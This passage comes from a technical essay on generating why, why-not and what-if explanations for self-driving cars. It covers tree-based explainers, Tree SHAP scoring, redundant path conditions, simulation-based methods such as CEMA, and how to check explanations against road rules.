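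Other systems leave the law in ordinary language and look up the relevant passage during the drive. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find relevant rules in a local driver's handbook and revise the driving plan to follow them. *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) retrieves passages from traffic regulations and has a language model assess whether an action complies. The model also separates mandatory rules from safety guidance. This distinction matters in the UK, where the Highway Code uses "MUST" for legal duties and "should" for advice.

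Even a low error rate per condition would be a problem for a rule like 129. The regulations contain 17 conditions: safety, necessity, the eight reasons for crossing and seven further details, such as speed and signs. If a model translated each condition correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole rule right only 42% of the time. At 99% accuracy per condition, it would do so 84% of the time. These rates are illustrative, not measured, but they show why an accuracy score averaged over short rules is a poor guide to accuracy on long ones.

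A score also depends on the reference answer. If researchers wrote the reference formula from the Highway Code, a model could match it and still omit the three exceptions that appear only in the regulations. Retrieval can also miss relevant rules. A search for "solid white line" will find Rule 129 but may miss Rule 105, which contains the duty to obey a police officer and never mentions white lines.

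Lawyers can read a formula and engineers can run it on test scenes, so they can catch a mistake before the car leaves the factory. A retrieval error, however, happens during a drive, and the passenger may hear a fluent sentence that cites a real rule that doesn't apply. For the legal part of an explanation, it is therefore safer to use a language model to draft rules in advance for people to check.

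### The rules missing from the trained forest

The Oxford group's trained model uses none of these methods. The scene tree in the thesis includes rules, but the 2022 random forest takes no rules as input. Omeiza and colleagues published eight sample explanations, a why and a what-if explanation for each of four scenes. None of them cites a road rule, though the instructor sometimes did.

The paper uses "constraint" in two senses, which can be confusing. The first is a constraint on the vehicle's planning, such as a road rule. The second is an input to the what-if algorithm that specifies a column the algorithm must leave unchanged, such as the ego vehicle's plan, and has no legal content.

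The group's scoring method gave no incentive to add rules either. The reference sentences came from tags on the road users that had influenced the driver. A generated sentence that correctly added "and drivers must obey traffic lights" would have contained words absent from its reference, so its word-overlap score would probably have fallen. In the earlier user study, people wrote the explanations by hand from templates, so it did not test automatic rule selection.

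Adding a rule column to the table would not necessarily fix this. Suppose the new column is "a signal requires the car to stop", and a program fills it in from the colour of the light. The column repeats information already in the table, so the training algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. Some trees would test the light and others the rule, and whether the passenger's explanation mentioned the law would depend on which tree the explainer selected. A rule column becomes informative when it combines facts that the other columns lack, such as road markings, speeds and an officer's signals.

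The quickest repair would be to label the forest's red-light branches with Rule 109. The output would then fill the Oxford template, but it would look better founded than it is, because the forest would still have learned only that the instructor tended to stop when the light was not green.

### Complying with a rule and acting because of it

"The car stopped because the light is red and drivers must wait at a red light" suggests that the rule influenced the car. A label or an after-the-fact checker supports only the weaker statement "The car stopped at the red light, as the law requires." That may be enough for an insurer, but an engineer who wants to predict whether the car will obey the same rule again needs to know whether the rule had any effect.

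A rule affects the car's action when the driving software uses it to choose that action. The software can do this through a tree policy that tests the rule on its decision path, or through a checker that runs before the car moves and can reject a plan. For example, the planner might propose to overtake, then switch to waiting after the checker rejects that plan under Rule 129. The log of that rejection is good evidence that the rule was a reason for waiting. If the same checker ran on a recording an hour later, its result would show only that waiting was lawful.

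Where no such log exists, engineers can replay the scene with the rule switched off and see whether the action changes. This test can mislead when either of two reasons would be enough to produce the action. Suppose the car is following a cyclist at 14 mph beside a solid white line while a bus approaches in the opposite lane. The car stays behind the cyclist. If the engineers switch off Rule 129, it still stays behind because of the bus. If they restore the rule and remove the bus, it stays behind because the cyclist is moving too fast for the rule's exception. The car overtakes only if they remove both. Changing one factor at a time would therefore suggest that neither the rule nor the bus mattered.

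## Tracing the path to answer why

To answer a passenger who asks why the car stopped, a program has to find the conditions that led to "stop" and decide which of them to mention. The Oxford group described two ways to do this, one for the scene tree and one for the trained forest.

### Reading a sentence off the scene tree

A scene tree for the red light might have two branches. One runs from "light ahead is red" through "drivers must wait at a red light" to "stop". The other runs from "light ahead is green" through "drivers may go if the way is clear" to "move". The program knows that the car stopped, so it takes the branch that ends in "stop" and collects the entries along it:

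E = ⟨stop, traffic light red ahead, drivers must wait at a red light⟩

These entries fill the gaps in Omeiza's template. A "what" explanation needs only the first.

Deciding what is relevant is the hard part. If a pedestrian is crossing in front of the car while the light is red, two branches that end in "stop" could both fit the scene. Omeiza illustrates the traversal with a diagram of a left turn but does not give a procedure for choosing between branches. His step-by-step algorithms work on trained trees instead.

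The first of these algorithms also had no way of choosing which conditions to report. Omeiza tried it on models that estimate collision risk, and one of its explanations gave six conditions for calling a nearby vehicle "high risk". One condition was that a quantity named "alpha5" lay between −180.2083 and 0 radians per second. An engineer debugging the model might want all six, but a passenger would not. Omeiza acknowledges that the algorithm reports every condition on the path, gives no measure of confidence and produces text that ordinary people can't understand.

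### The 2022 algorithm

The version that Omeiza and colleagues applied to driving actions adds a selection step and a confidence measure. It takes a trained model, one row describing the scene and the action that the model predicts for that row. If the model is a random forest, the program works as follows:

1. It scores how much each input, such as the traffic light, contributed to the predicted action. The scores come from the whole forest.
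2. It discards the trees that voted for a different action.
3. It collects the decision paths of the remaining trees and picks the tree with the most features that recur across those paths.
4. It takes the decision path through that tree.
5. It merges repeated conditions on the same feature.
6. It keeps the conditions whose features have the highest scores.
7. It calculates the entropy of the leaf at the end of the path.
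8. It converts the action and the remaining conditions into English.

With a single decision tree, the program skips steps 2 and 3. If the forest predicts a number, such as a collision risk, the program picks the tree whose prediction is closest to the median.

A path can test the same feature several times, so those tests need to be merged. "Below 50" and "below 10" become "below 10", and adding "above 2" gives "between 2 and 10". In the driving table the numbers are codes for road users, so merging narrows down what the road user could be. With the codes from the earlier example (1 for a stopped vehicle, 2 for a crossing pedestrian and 3 for a moving vehicle), "below 2.5" leaves the stopped vehicle and the pedestrian. Adding "above 1.5" leaves only the pedestrian.

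The conversion into English uses a fixed phrase for each condition. This probably explains why the London example oddly says "Traffic light is not green" when the light was red. The phrase describes the tree's test, which an amber light might also have passed. A program could look up the colour in the row and write "red" instead. Passengers would find that more natural, but an engineer would no longer see that the tree treats red and amber alike.

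The program explains the action the forest predicts, which may not be the action the car took. In one published example, the car changed lane to the right, but the forest predicted "move" and the explanation was that the car moved straight because the light was green. For a later simulator study, Omeiza made the program switch to hand-written rules when the forest predicted the wrong action. An explainer in a real vehicle could detect the mismatch too, because it would have access to the car's actual action.

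### A toy tree

Suppose a small tree has learned from 1,000 recorded situations. Its root tests whether the light is red, and its four leaves contain these examples:

| Light red? | Vehicle stopped ahead? | Next lane free? | Training examples in the leaf | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | Not tested | 190 stop, 10 move | Stop |
| No | No | Not tested | 500 move | Move |
| No | Yes | Yes | 153 change lane, 17 stop | Change lane |
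| No | Yes | No | 130 stop | Stop |

At a red light the path has one condition, so there is nothing to merge or rank. The explanation is "The car stopped because the light is red." Its leaf entropy, calculated from the 200 training examples in the leaf, is:

H = −(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

With four possible actions, the maximum is 2 bits. In the tests by Omeiza and colleagues, the median was 0.95 bits and the highest value 1.46. In a leaf with only two actions, 0.95 bits corresponds to a split of about 63 to 37, so the typical explanation came from a leaf whose examples disagreed a good deal. (Whether a low entropy goes with a good explanation is a separate question, which belongs with rare scenarios.)

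Now suppose the light is green, the delivery van is stopped ahead and the next lane is free. The path has three conditions and ends at "change lane". The conditions' importance scores are 0.40 for the stopped vehicle, 0.25 for the free lane and 0.10 for the light. The program always keeps the condition with the highest score, and it keeps any other whose score is less than 50% below that. It keeps the free lane, whose score is 37.5% lower, and drops the light, whose score is 75% lower. The explanation is "The car changed lane because a vehicle was stopped ahead and the next lane was free."

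This is what a person would probably say, and it leaves out the green light that made the unfiltered sentence awkward. But the 50% threshold is the designers' choice. If the top score is 0.40, the program includes a condition that scores 0.21 but not one that scores 0.19. Because the threshold is relative to the top score, the program gives at least one reason even when all the scores are tiny.

### How Tree SHAP scores the conditions

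The scores come from Tree SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value in game theory. The Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players according to how much each one adds on joining the others. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the model's output for the predicted action. The score of input i is

φᵢ = (1/N) Σ [M(S ∪ {i}) − M(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

where N is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group. M(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. A common version of Tree SHAP deals with an unknown input by following both branches of its test and averaging the results in proportion to the training examples.

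In the toy tree, 153 of the 1,000 examples are lane changes, so the output for "change lane" is 0.153 when nothing is known. With the full van scene it is 0.90. The three scores divide up the difference of 0.747. For the stopped vehicle, the calculation is:

| Already known | Output without the vehicle | Output with the vehicle | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.153 | 0.408 | 0.255 | 1/3 |
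| Light not red | 0.191 | 0.510 | 0.319 | 1/6 |
| Next lane free | 0.270 | 0.720 | 0.450 | 1/6 |
| Both | 0.338 | 0.900 | 0.562 | 1/3 |

Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results gives 0.40. The same calculation gives about 0.25 for the free lane and 0.10 for the light.

An input that counts against the predicted action gets a negative score. Omeiza and colleagues select only high positive scores, so their explanations omit these inputs. That suits a why question, but an investigator might well want to know that the forest predicted "move" despite a pedestrian.

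Omeiza also tried a simpler method called local increments, which follows the path from the root and credits each test with the change it makes in the share of training examples that have the predicted action. In the van scene, the share of lane changes rises from 0.153 to 0.191 after the light test, to 0.51 after the vehicle test and to 0.90 after the lane test. The light scores about 0.04, the vehicle 0.32 and the free lane 0.39. The free lane now ranks above the vehicle, mainly because the tree tests it last. Tree SHAP reduces this dependence on test order by averaging over all the orders in which the inputs could become known.

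Omeiza preferred Tree SHAP for a different reason, namely that its explanations overlapped more with the reference sentences. That is a reasonable way to choose a wording, but it doesn't show which method describes the forest better. He had earlier compared the collision-risk explanations with Tree SHAP and found that they agreed closely. The 2022 algorithm can't be checked this way because it includes Tree SHAP.

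### One tree in place of a forest

The scores in step 1 come from all the trees, while the conditions and the leaf entropy come from the tree picked in step 3. The explanation can therefore be misleading even when every step works as designed.

For example, a forest might have three very small trees. Tree A outputs "stop" if the light is red, tree B if a vehicle is stopped ahead, and tree C if a pedestrian is crossing. Otherwise, each outputs "move". If the car is at a red light behind a stopped vehicle and nobody is crossing, A and B vote for "stop", C votes for "move", and the forest predicts "stop" by two votes to one.

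If the program picks tree A, the explanation is "The car stopped because the light is red." This is true of tree A but not of the forest, because at a red light with an empty road ahead, B and C would outvote A and the forest would predict "move". The forest's "stop" prediction depended on both the red light and the stationary vehicle. Tree SHAP could give both of them high scores, but the program selects only from the conditions on A's path, which don't include the vehicle.

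The leaf entropy doesn't reveal the problem. Tree A's leaf might contain only stops, and so have zero entropy, even though the forest was one vote away from the opposite prediction. Reporting the vote alongside the entropy would take almost no extra work and would at least warn an investigator.

The rule for picking the tree may also favour long paths. If the program simply counts recurring features, a path that tests all five inputs will contain them all. The selection step then has to shorten the path that this rule picked.

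A single decision tree avoids all this, because its one path fully determines its output. Omeiza and colleagues also trained one but used the forest because it was more accurate. They could have kept the forest and tested the explanation against it. If each of the five inputs had ten possible entries, there would be 100,000 possible rows, few enough for a computer to run the forest on every one and check whether the stated conditions always lead to the predicted action. This check would become impractical with the richer encodings of recent years.

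### Conditions the outcome did not need

Even in a single tree, the path can contain conditions that made no difference. Suppose a tree tests first for a red light and then for a crossing pedestrian, and outputs "stop" if it finds either. If the light is green and a pedestrian is crossing, a literal reading of the path gives the explanation "The car stopped because the light was not red and a pedestrian was crossing." The first reason is wrong, because the tree would also have output "stop" at a red light.

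Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, call such a path explanation-redundant. They compare it with a minimal set of conditions that guarantees the output. A set E guarantees output π when

for every possible input x: if x meets all the conditions in E, then μ(x) = π

where μ(x) is the tree's output for x. The set is minimal if removing any condition would break the guarantee. In the pedestrian example, "pedestrian crossing" is a minimal set on its own.

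To find a minimal set, the program simply removes one condition from the path, lets that feature take any value, and looks for a path to a different output that is compatible with the remaining conditions. It restores the condition if it finds such a path, leaves it out otherwise, and then moves on to the next one. Izza and colleagues tested this on trees from two learning tools and report results for 30 public datasets, none of them about driving. On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant with one tool and 46.9% with the other. Removing the redundancy took well under a second per tree on average.

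Even a decision tree optimised to be small can still have redundant conditions in its paths. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) examined published trees that other researchers had optimised in this way. Between 55% and 75% of the paths contained redundant conditions, and one path had five conditions where two were enough.

They also prove that some redundancy is unavoidable. For example, suppose a car must stop if any of ten hazards is present. Whichever hazard the tree tests first, a "yes" leads to "stop" and a "no" leaves the same problem with nine hazards. So whatever the order of the tests, the tree must contain a path with nine "no" answers followed by one "yes", although the "yes" is enough to explain the stop.

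Changing the order of the tests changes which scenes get poor explanations. If the small tree tested for the pedestrian before the light, the path in the green-light scene would contain only the pedestrian. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) calls two trees predictively equivalent when they give the same output for every input. Such trees can still have different paths, so two cars whose trees always choose the same action could give a passenger different reasons for it.

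The importance filter in the Oxford algorithm sometimes has the same effect as a redundancy test, but it can also remove conditions that are needed. In the pedestrian example, it removes "light not red" because that condition counts against stopping and so has a negative score. In the van scene, all three conditions are needed, because the toy tree would output "stop" if the light were red. The filter still removes the light condition, and the remaining conditions no longer guarantee a lane change. This matters little to a passenger, who can see the green light, but an engineer who read the explanation as a rule would wrongly expect the car to change lane at a red light too.

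A weakness of minimal sets is that they can leave out one of two sufficient reasons. Suppose the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing. The path through the small tree ends at the red light, so the explanation includes only the light. "Pedestrian crossing" would also guarantee a stop, but it is not on the path. Izza and colleagues distinguish explanations restricted to the path from unrestricted ones, which can use any fact about the scene, and they show how to list all the minimal sets. They chose the restricted kind for the 2022 paper because it relates directly to the structure of the tree. In a car, the unrestricted kind seems better, because a passenger who sees someone walk in front of the car will want to know that the software took account of them.

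Redundancy matters more when there are more inputs. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) points out that redundant conditions do not make an explanation incorrect but can make it too long for people to take in. The Oxford table has five inputs, so a merged path has at most five conditions, and a few redundant ones are tolerable. Describing six nearby objects takes 24 columns, and with that many, redundant conditions could easily obscure the reason.

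The redundancy check can also keep unnecessary conditions, because it considers every combination of inputs, including impossible ones. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) shows that ignoring the links between features can produce superfluous explanations. Suppose the driving table has one column for the colour of the light and another, derived from it, for whether a signal requires the car to stop. A path to "move" might contain both "light is green" and "no signal requires a stop". The check could keep both conditions because it allows for a green light that requires cars to stop. If the designer specifies that this can't happen, the program can drop the second condition.

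### When a split condition is called a cause

Omeiza and colleagues call the merged conditions "causes" and define a cause as "a split condition for a feature at a node". This definition describes the tree, and the learning algorithm picks a split because it separates the recorded actions well. A feature can separate those actions without having influenced the driver.

One published explanation, "Vehicle is moving on ego's lane, so ego moves", has an entropy of zero. The vehicle ahead may have mattered, since a driver can't move off into a stationary car. But at a junction, both cars often move because the light has turned green.

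Suppose there are 100 recorded frames from such junctions:

| Light | Vehicle ahead | Frames | Driver's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Moving | 48 | Move |
| Red | Stopped | 48 | Stop |
| Red | Moving | 2 | Stop |
| Green | Stopped | 2 | Stop |

A test for a green light puts 48 moves and 2 stops on one side and 50 stops on the other. A test for a moving vehicle gives the same split, with the same leaf entropy of about 0.24 bits. If a depth limit allows only one more test, an arbitrary tie-break determines whether the passenger hears about the light or the vehicle. Tree SHAP can't resolve this, because it measures what contributed to the tree's output, and an input that the tree never tests contributes nothing.

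The four rare frames show that the driver needed both a green light and a moving vehicle ahead. Without them in the recordings, even a tree with no size limit would need only one of the two tests. More frames of the common kind wouldn't help. Researchers would need scenes in which the light is green but the vehicle ahead is stopped, or the light is red but the vehicle is moving. They could record these on the road or create them in a simulator, where they can change the light and the vehicle separately.

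Without such scenes, the forest supports a weaker explanation than the Oxford template produces: "The car stopped. In recorded scenes like this one, the driver usually stopped when the light was not green." Few passengers would want to hear this clumsier wording at every junction, but an investigator could check it against the recordings.

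## Answering why not and what if

A what-if explanation compares the path the scene followed through the tree with another path that ends in a different action. The conditions that differ between the two paths are the ones that would have to change. Omeiza uses the same procedure for why-not explanations, which he calls "a trivial case" of what-if explanations as far as the programming goes. If the conditions for moving are known, the ones that did not hold are the reasons the car did not move.

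### From the actual leaf to another leaf

The algorithm first appeared in a study of collision risk, and Omeiza and colleagues later adapted it to driving actions. When someone names an alternative action, the program works as follows:

1. It takes the leaf that the scene reached and a leaf with the alternative action.
2. It finds their lowest common ancestor, which is the last node that both paths pass through.
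3. It negates the condition that the scene met at that node.
4. It collects the remaining conditions from there down to the alternative leaf.
5. It merges repeated conditions and converts the result into English.

The toy tree tests for a red light, then for a vehicle stopped ahead, then for a free lane. The car has stopped at a red light, and a passenger asks what would make it move. The paths to "stop" and "move" separate at the root, so the explanation negates "the light is red" and adds the other condition on the path to "move". The passenger is told, "The car would move if the light were not red and no vehicle were stopped ahead."

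If the road beyond the light is empty, the second condition already holds, so it isn't a change. The published algorithm doesn't remove such conditions, but a program could easily do so by comparing each one with the row that describes the scene. The same comparison produces the why-not explanation. On an empty road, the car did not move because the light was red, and if a vehicle was stopped ahead, the explanation includes that as well.

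A what-if explanation can reveal something that the why explanation omits. In the London red-light scene, the why explanation left out the stationary vehicle, but the what-if explanation required both a green light and a free lane.

If nobody names an alternative, the program looks for the nearest leaf with a different action. It tries the leaf next to the actual one, then climbs one level at a time, searching the other branch at each level. When the car changes lane to pass the delivery van, the neighbouring leaf is "stop", so the explanation is "The car would have stopped if the next lane had not been free." This doesn't tell a passenger why the car didn't carry straight on. If she had named that alternative, the paths would have separated at the test for a stopped vehicle, and the explanation would have been "The car would have carried straight on if no vehicle had been stopped ahead."

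### Inputs that must stay the same

The 2022 version lets the designer forbid changes to chosen inputs. If the state of the next lane must stay the same in the van scene, the program can't use the neighbouring "stop" leaf, so it goes back up the tree to the vehicle test and finds "move" instead.

In the London red-light scene, Omeiza and colleagues applied this constraint to the vehicle's plan. Without it, the program might have reported that the car would move if its plan were different, which would not help a passenger. They also took the alternative action from the plan. The car was due to go straight next, so the program explained what would let the car move.

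A constraint can rule out every answer. If the program may not change the red light, for example, no path in the toy tree leads to "move". That result is worth reporting because it means no other change in the scene would have made the tree choose "move".

### When one tree changes its vote

If everything else stays the same, the collected conditions guarantee the alternative action in a single decision tree, but in a random forest they guarantee only that the selected tree changes its vote. In the earlier forest, three tiny trees test for a red light, a stopped vehicle and a crossing pedestrian. If all three hazards are present and the program selects the first tree, the explanation is "The car would move if the light were not red." But with a green light, the other two trees would still vote for "stop", so the majority decision would still be to stop.

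The remedy is to change the row as the explanation describes and run the whole forest on it before telling the passenger anything. The 2022 algorithm doesn't do this. It also requires the alternative action to differ from the prediction only when it picks the alternative itself, not when someone supplies it. That may explain an odd result in the scene where the forest mistook a right lane change for "move". The what-if explanation gave a condition for moving straight, that a vehicle should be stopped in the outgoing lane, even though the forest had already predicted moving straight.

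Twenty licensed UK drivers rated sample explanations from the 2022 study. On average, 13 of them judged the what-if explanations for stops correct, but fewer than seven did so for moves. These figures are only a rough guide because there were three videos per action.

### The collision-risk study

In *Assessing and Explaining Collision Risk in Dynamic Environments for Autonomous Driving Safety* (2021), Nahata, Omeiza and colleagues first tried the algorithm on models that predict how much danger another road user poses to the ego vehicle. They used the first 300 scenes of the Lyft Level 5 dataset, which comes from 20 autonomous vehicles. Each scene lasts about 25 seconds, for a total of roughly two hours of driving.

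The inputs are physical quantities, unlike the lane descriptions in the later London table. They include the distance between the ego vehicle and the other road user, the speed and acceleration of each, their relative speed and the ego vehicle's destination. Two inputs estimate the time to collision. The simpler one is

T₁ = −d / ḋ

where d is the distance between the closest points of the two road users and ḋ is the rate at which it changes. A vehicle 10 metres away that is closing at 5 metres per second has a T₁ of 2 seconds. The other estimate also takes acceleration into account. Fourteen "loom rates" measure how fast the left and right edges of the other road user move across the view from seven points on the ego vehicle. They help to distinguish a vehicle that will hit the car from one that will pass in front of it.

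The researchers trained models to predict risk 1, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. They labelled a road user "high risk" if it was actually less than 10 metres away at that later time, reasoning that a collision is unlikely at a greater distance. For a finer scale, they used a score that falls with distance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres. Both labels measure closeness, so the models learn to predict whether a road user will be near rather than whether there will be a crash. A car driving safely alongside in the next lane, for example, counts as high risk.

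A single decision tree predicted the score much worse than a random forest did. The table gives each model's R², the share of the variation in the score that it accounted for.

| Time ahead | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 3 seconds | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 5 seconds | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The gap was much smaller when the models only had to separate high risk from low. At one second, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.87 for the tree and 0.90 for the forest. At three seconds, the tree scored slightly higher. An engineer who needs only a warning could therefore use the single tree, with little loss in F1 score, and avoid having to choose one tree from a forest.

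Nahata and colleagues illustrated the explanations with one vehicle near a stationary ego vehicle. The forest predicted a risk of 0.49 one second ahead. The program then found two conditions for bringing the risk below 0.3. One of the loom rates should be above zero, and the other vehicle's speed should be above 6.8 metres per second (about 15 mph). When the researchers set that speed to 7 metres per second, the predicted risk fell to 0.26. They explain that a faster vehicle would get farther ahead of the ego vehicle.

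This check, which the later driving-action algorithm lacks, confirms that the explanation was right about the forest in this case. But it is one example, and the paper doesn't report how often such checks succeed.

### Nearness in the tree and on the road

A what-if explanation is most useful when it describes a small change. Nahata and colleagues define it as one that contains the smallest change in the input that gives a different outcome. The algorithm, however, finds a nearby leaf, and which leaves are nearby depends on the order of the tests in the tree.

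Suppose the car is driving on a clear road with a green light and a free lane beside it, and a passenger asks what would make it stop. The toy tree has two "stop" leaves, one that requires only a red light and one that requires both a vehicle stopped ahead and no free lane beside the car. A program that climbs from the "move" leaf one level at a time reaches the second leaf first, because the test for a red light is at the top of the tree. It would tell the passenger about two changes without mentioning that a red light alone would be enough. The published algorithm takes the alternative leaf as given and has no rule for choosing between several leaves with the same action.

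A better measure would count the changes to the scene:

cost(leaf) = Σ wᵢ

where the sum covers only the conditions on the leaf's path that the scene does not already meet, and wᵢ expresses how large or unlikely each change is. The program could calculate this for every leaf in a single tree and choose the cheapest. If every weight is 1, the red light costs 1 and the blocked road costs 2. The weights are still the designer's judgement, since somebody has to decide whether a light turning red is a smaller change than a van pulling out.

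The collision-risk study contains a more extreme case. For the same vehicle at the same moment, the classifying forest predicted "high risk", and the program reported that the risk would be low if the vehicle were travelling at more than 23.5 metres per second (about 53 mph). Its actual speed was below about 11 mph. The change involved a single condition in the tree, but no vehicle could speed up that much within the one second that the prediction covered.

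Searching the rows directly instead of through the tree doesn't guarantee a small change either. In *A Framework for Explaining Accident Scenarios for Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Wahbi, Mansy and colleagues trained a random forest on simulated crashes and used a program called DiCE to generate similar rows for which the forest predicted no accident. They measured closeness by adding up the differences between the inputs. In an example with a stationary obstacle, the generated row was farther from the original than an existing no-accident row in their test data, and they concluded that the search for the closest alternative had failed.

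In that row, the brakes now work and the obstacle detector's range drops from 60 to 33. Working brakes obviously help avoid a crash, but a shorter detection range can hardly have helped. A simple sum of differences also counts the change in range as 27 and the change in brakes as 1, so the inputs need a common scale before summing.

### Inputs that cannot change alone

Nahata and colleagues raised the other vehicle's speed to 7 metres per second and reported no change to any other input. But the ego vehicle was stationary, so the relative speed of the two vehicles had to equal the other vehicle's speed. If the relative speed input stayed at its old value of at most about 5 metres per second, the inputs described an impossible situation. The time to collision and the loom rates also depend on speed and should have changed.

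The forest still produces a number for an impossible row. One tree may use the new speed while another uses the old relative speed, so the prediction can mix two different scenes. A sounder check would change the vehicle's speed, recalculate every input that depends on it and then run the forest.

Recalculation could even reverse the advice. A vehicle 10 metres away and closing at 5 metres per second would arrive in 2 seconds, but at 7 metres per second it would arrive in 1.4 seconds. The explanation "Risk would be lower if the other vehicle were faster" makes sense only for a vehicle that is moving away, but it does not include that restriction.

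The London table has a milder version of the problem. A program can change the light to green and leave the vehicle ahead stopped. That scene is possible, but the queue usually starts to move when a light turns green. Leaving that vehicle stopped therefore gives the wrong answer if a passenger asks what would happen after the light changed, but it is the right choice if an engineer wants to know whether the light alone was holding the car back.

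Even when the row is consistent, the fall from 0.49 to 0.26 is evidence only about the forest, whose predictions rest on patterns in the recordings. No experiment tested whether making a vehicle drive faster would put it farther from the ego vehicle.

### Replaying the scene in simulation

A simulator can compute the consequences of a change. If the program makes the vehicle ahead brake, the distance to it shrinks, other vehicles react and the ego vehicle's planner makes a new decision. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method that uses such simulations to explain a planner's decisions without training a surrogate tree.

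Suppose another vehicle pulls in front of the ego vehicle and slows down, and the ego vehicle changes lane. To explain the lane change, CEMA goes back a few seconds, to before it happened, and simulates 100 versions of what could have followed. In each one, it samples a destination and a path for every other vehicle from the planner's predictions, adjusted so that unlikely behaviour also occurs sometimes. The planner drives the ego vehicle, and CEMA records whether it changes lane again.

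CEMA gets two kinds of reason from these runs. One concerns the planner's goals, such as a short journey, gentle acceleration and no collisions. For each goal, it calculates

Δ = E[r | y = 1] − E[r | y = 0]

where r is the planner's reward for that goal, y is 1 in runs with a lane change and 0 in the others, and E is the average. The largest difference in this scene was in the time to reach the destination, so the explanation is that changing lane gets the car there sooner.

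The other kind of reason concerns what other vehicles did. CEMA describes each run with yes-or-no features, such as whether the other vehicle slowed down or turned right. It then fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each feature a weight, to predict whether the ego vehicle changed lanes. The features with the largest weights become the reasons. CEMA does this separately for the periods before and after the lane change began, because the same behaviour can matter in one period and not the other. In this scene, the reasons it found were that the other vehicle had cut in and was slowing down to turn.

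A passenger can also ask a what-if question by describing a change, and CEMA outputs the action the ego vehicle would have taken. With the Oxford algorithm, the passenger supplies the action instead. In one test scene, a vehicle in a queue stops and leaves a gap for the ego vehicle to merge. When asked what would have happened if that vehicle had gone straight on, CEMA answered that the ego vehicle would have slowed down and given way.

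Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated scenes, and its reasons agreed with those that experts had given. The experts had designed the planner, so they were well placed to know why it acted as it did. However, their team overlapped with the researchers' own, and four scenes is a small sample. When the researchers increased the number of vehicles in the lane-change scene to 20, which produced 180 mostly irrelevant features, CEMA still found the same main causes. Its ranking of causes also changed little when they used fewer simulations or made the predictions about other vehicles less accurate.

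They also had 200 people rate CEMA's explanations alongside the best ones other participants had written. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. These ratings measure perceived quality, so the comparison with the experts is better evidence that the reasons were correct.

CEMA varies the other vehicles' behaviour itself, so a correlation in its runs is better evidence of a cause than one in recorded traffic, but it isn't conclusive. For example, one feature is whether the other vehicle is slower than the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle speeds up after changing lane, that feature becomes true partly because of the lane change. Features measured before the manoeuvre don't have this problem, so reasons based on them deserve more confidence.

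The method also needs a planner that can be rerun in simulation and a reasonable model of how other road users behave. An accident investigator may have neither. A surrogate tree needs only recorded scenes and actions, which is its main practical advantage here.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) describes a later method, AXIS, in which a language model decides which simulations to run and sends queries to a driving simulator. One query removes a chosen vehicle from the start of the simulation. In the van scene, the language model could remove the van to test whether the ego vehicle still changes lane. This test is more targeted than 100 random variations, and an investigator could repeat it. But the language model has to choose suitable queries and interpret the results, so the log of queries and outcomes is worth keeping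 with the explanation.

### The rule that the alternative would have broken

In another of CEMA's test scenes, the ego vehicle has to give way at a junction but turns right without stopping, because another vehicle has stopped and left it room. When the passenger asks why it did not stop to give way, CEMA first answers that stopping would have increased the time to the goal. When asked for more, it adds that a collision would not have occurred. These answers reflect the planner's objectives, but the passenger probably wants to know whether the car was allowed to go. CEMA can't answer that, because neither its features nor the planner's rewards include a road rule.

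To give a rule-based explanation of why the car did not take an alternative action, the program must check that action against the rules that apply in the actual scene. For a car waiting at a red light, the explanation is "The car did not move because the light is red, and moving would have broken the rule that drivers must wait at a red light."

The program has to take the action from the "move" branch of the scene tree and test it against the rule on the "stop" branch that prohibits moving at a red light. The "move" branch isn't enough by itself because it covers when moving is allowed. It contains the green light and the rule that drivers may go if the way is clear.

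When a rule has an exception, the program also has to find which condition of the exception wasn't met. Suppose the delivery van is standing beside a solid white line, a bus is coming the other way, and a passenger asks why the car doesn't pass the van. "Because there is a solid white line" would be misleading, since drivers may cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe and necessary. Here the bus makes it unsafe. A correct explanation is "The car did not pass the van because it would have to cross a solid white line, which is allowed only when the road is clear, and a bus is coming."

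The failed condition also gives the what-if explanation: "The car could pass the van if no bus were coming." A program could find other ways to make the manoeuvre lawful, such as replacing the solid line with a broken one, but that won't happen during a passenger's trip. Constraints are useful here too, and should keep road markings and the law fixed while letting vehicles and signals change.

Sometimes the alternative breaks no rule. When the next lane is free and the markings allow the car to cross, it may lawfully pass the van or wait behind it. If it passes, no road rule can explain why it did not wait, so the reason has to come from the planner, for example that waiting would have taken longer. The junction question also implies that the car had a duty to stop, so the program should test both the action the car took and the one the passenger named, and check whether any vehicle had priority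 at that moment.

A rule check shows that the alternative was unlawful, but the planner may have rejected it for another reason. Simulation could help to find out whether the rule mattered. In the earlier example of a cyclist riding at 14 mph beside a solid white line, switching off the white-line rule made no difference because an oncoming bus also prevented the car from overtaking. Engineers could replay that scene with and without the rule in many variations, including some without the bus. In those runs, the car would overtake only when the rule was off, which would show that the rule affects the planner's decisions.

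## Whether the tree gives the driving system's real reasons

A decision path shows why the tree produced its output, but a passenger wants to know why the car acted. The answers match only if the tree and the driving system rely on the same conditions. That is hard to check, so researchers usually just measure how often the two choose the same action.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is the probability that the tree and the system choose the same action:

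F = P(T(x) = S(x))

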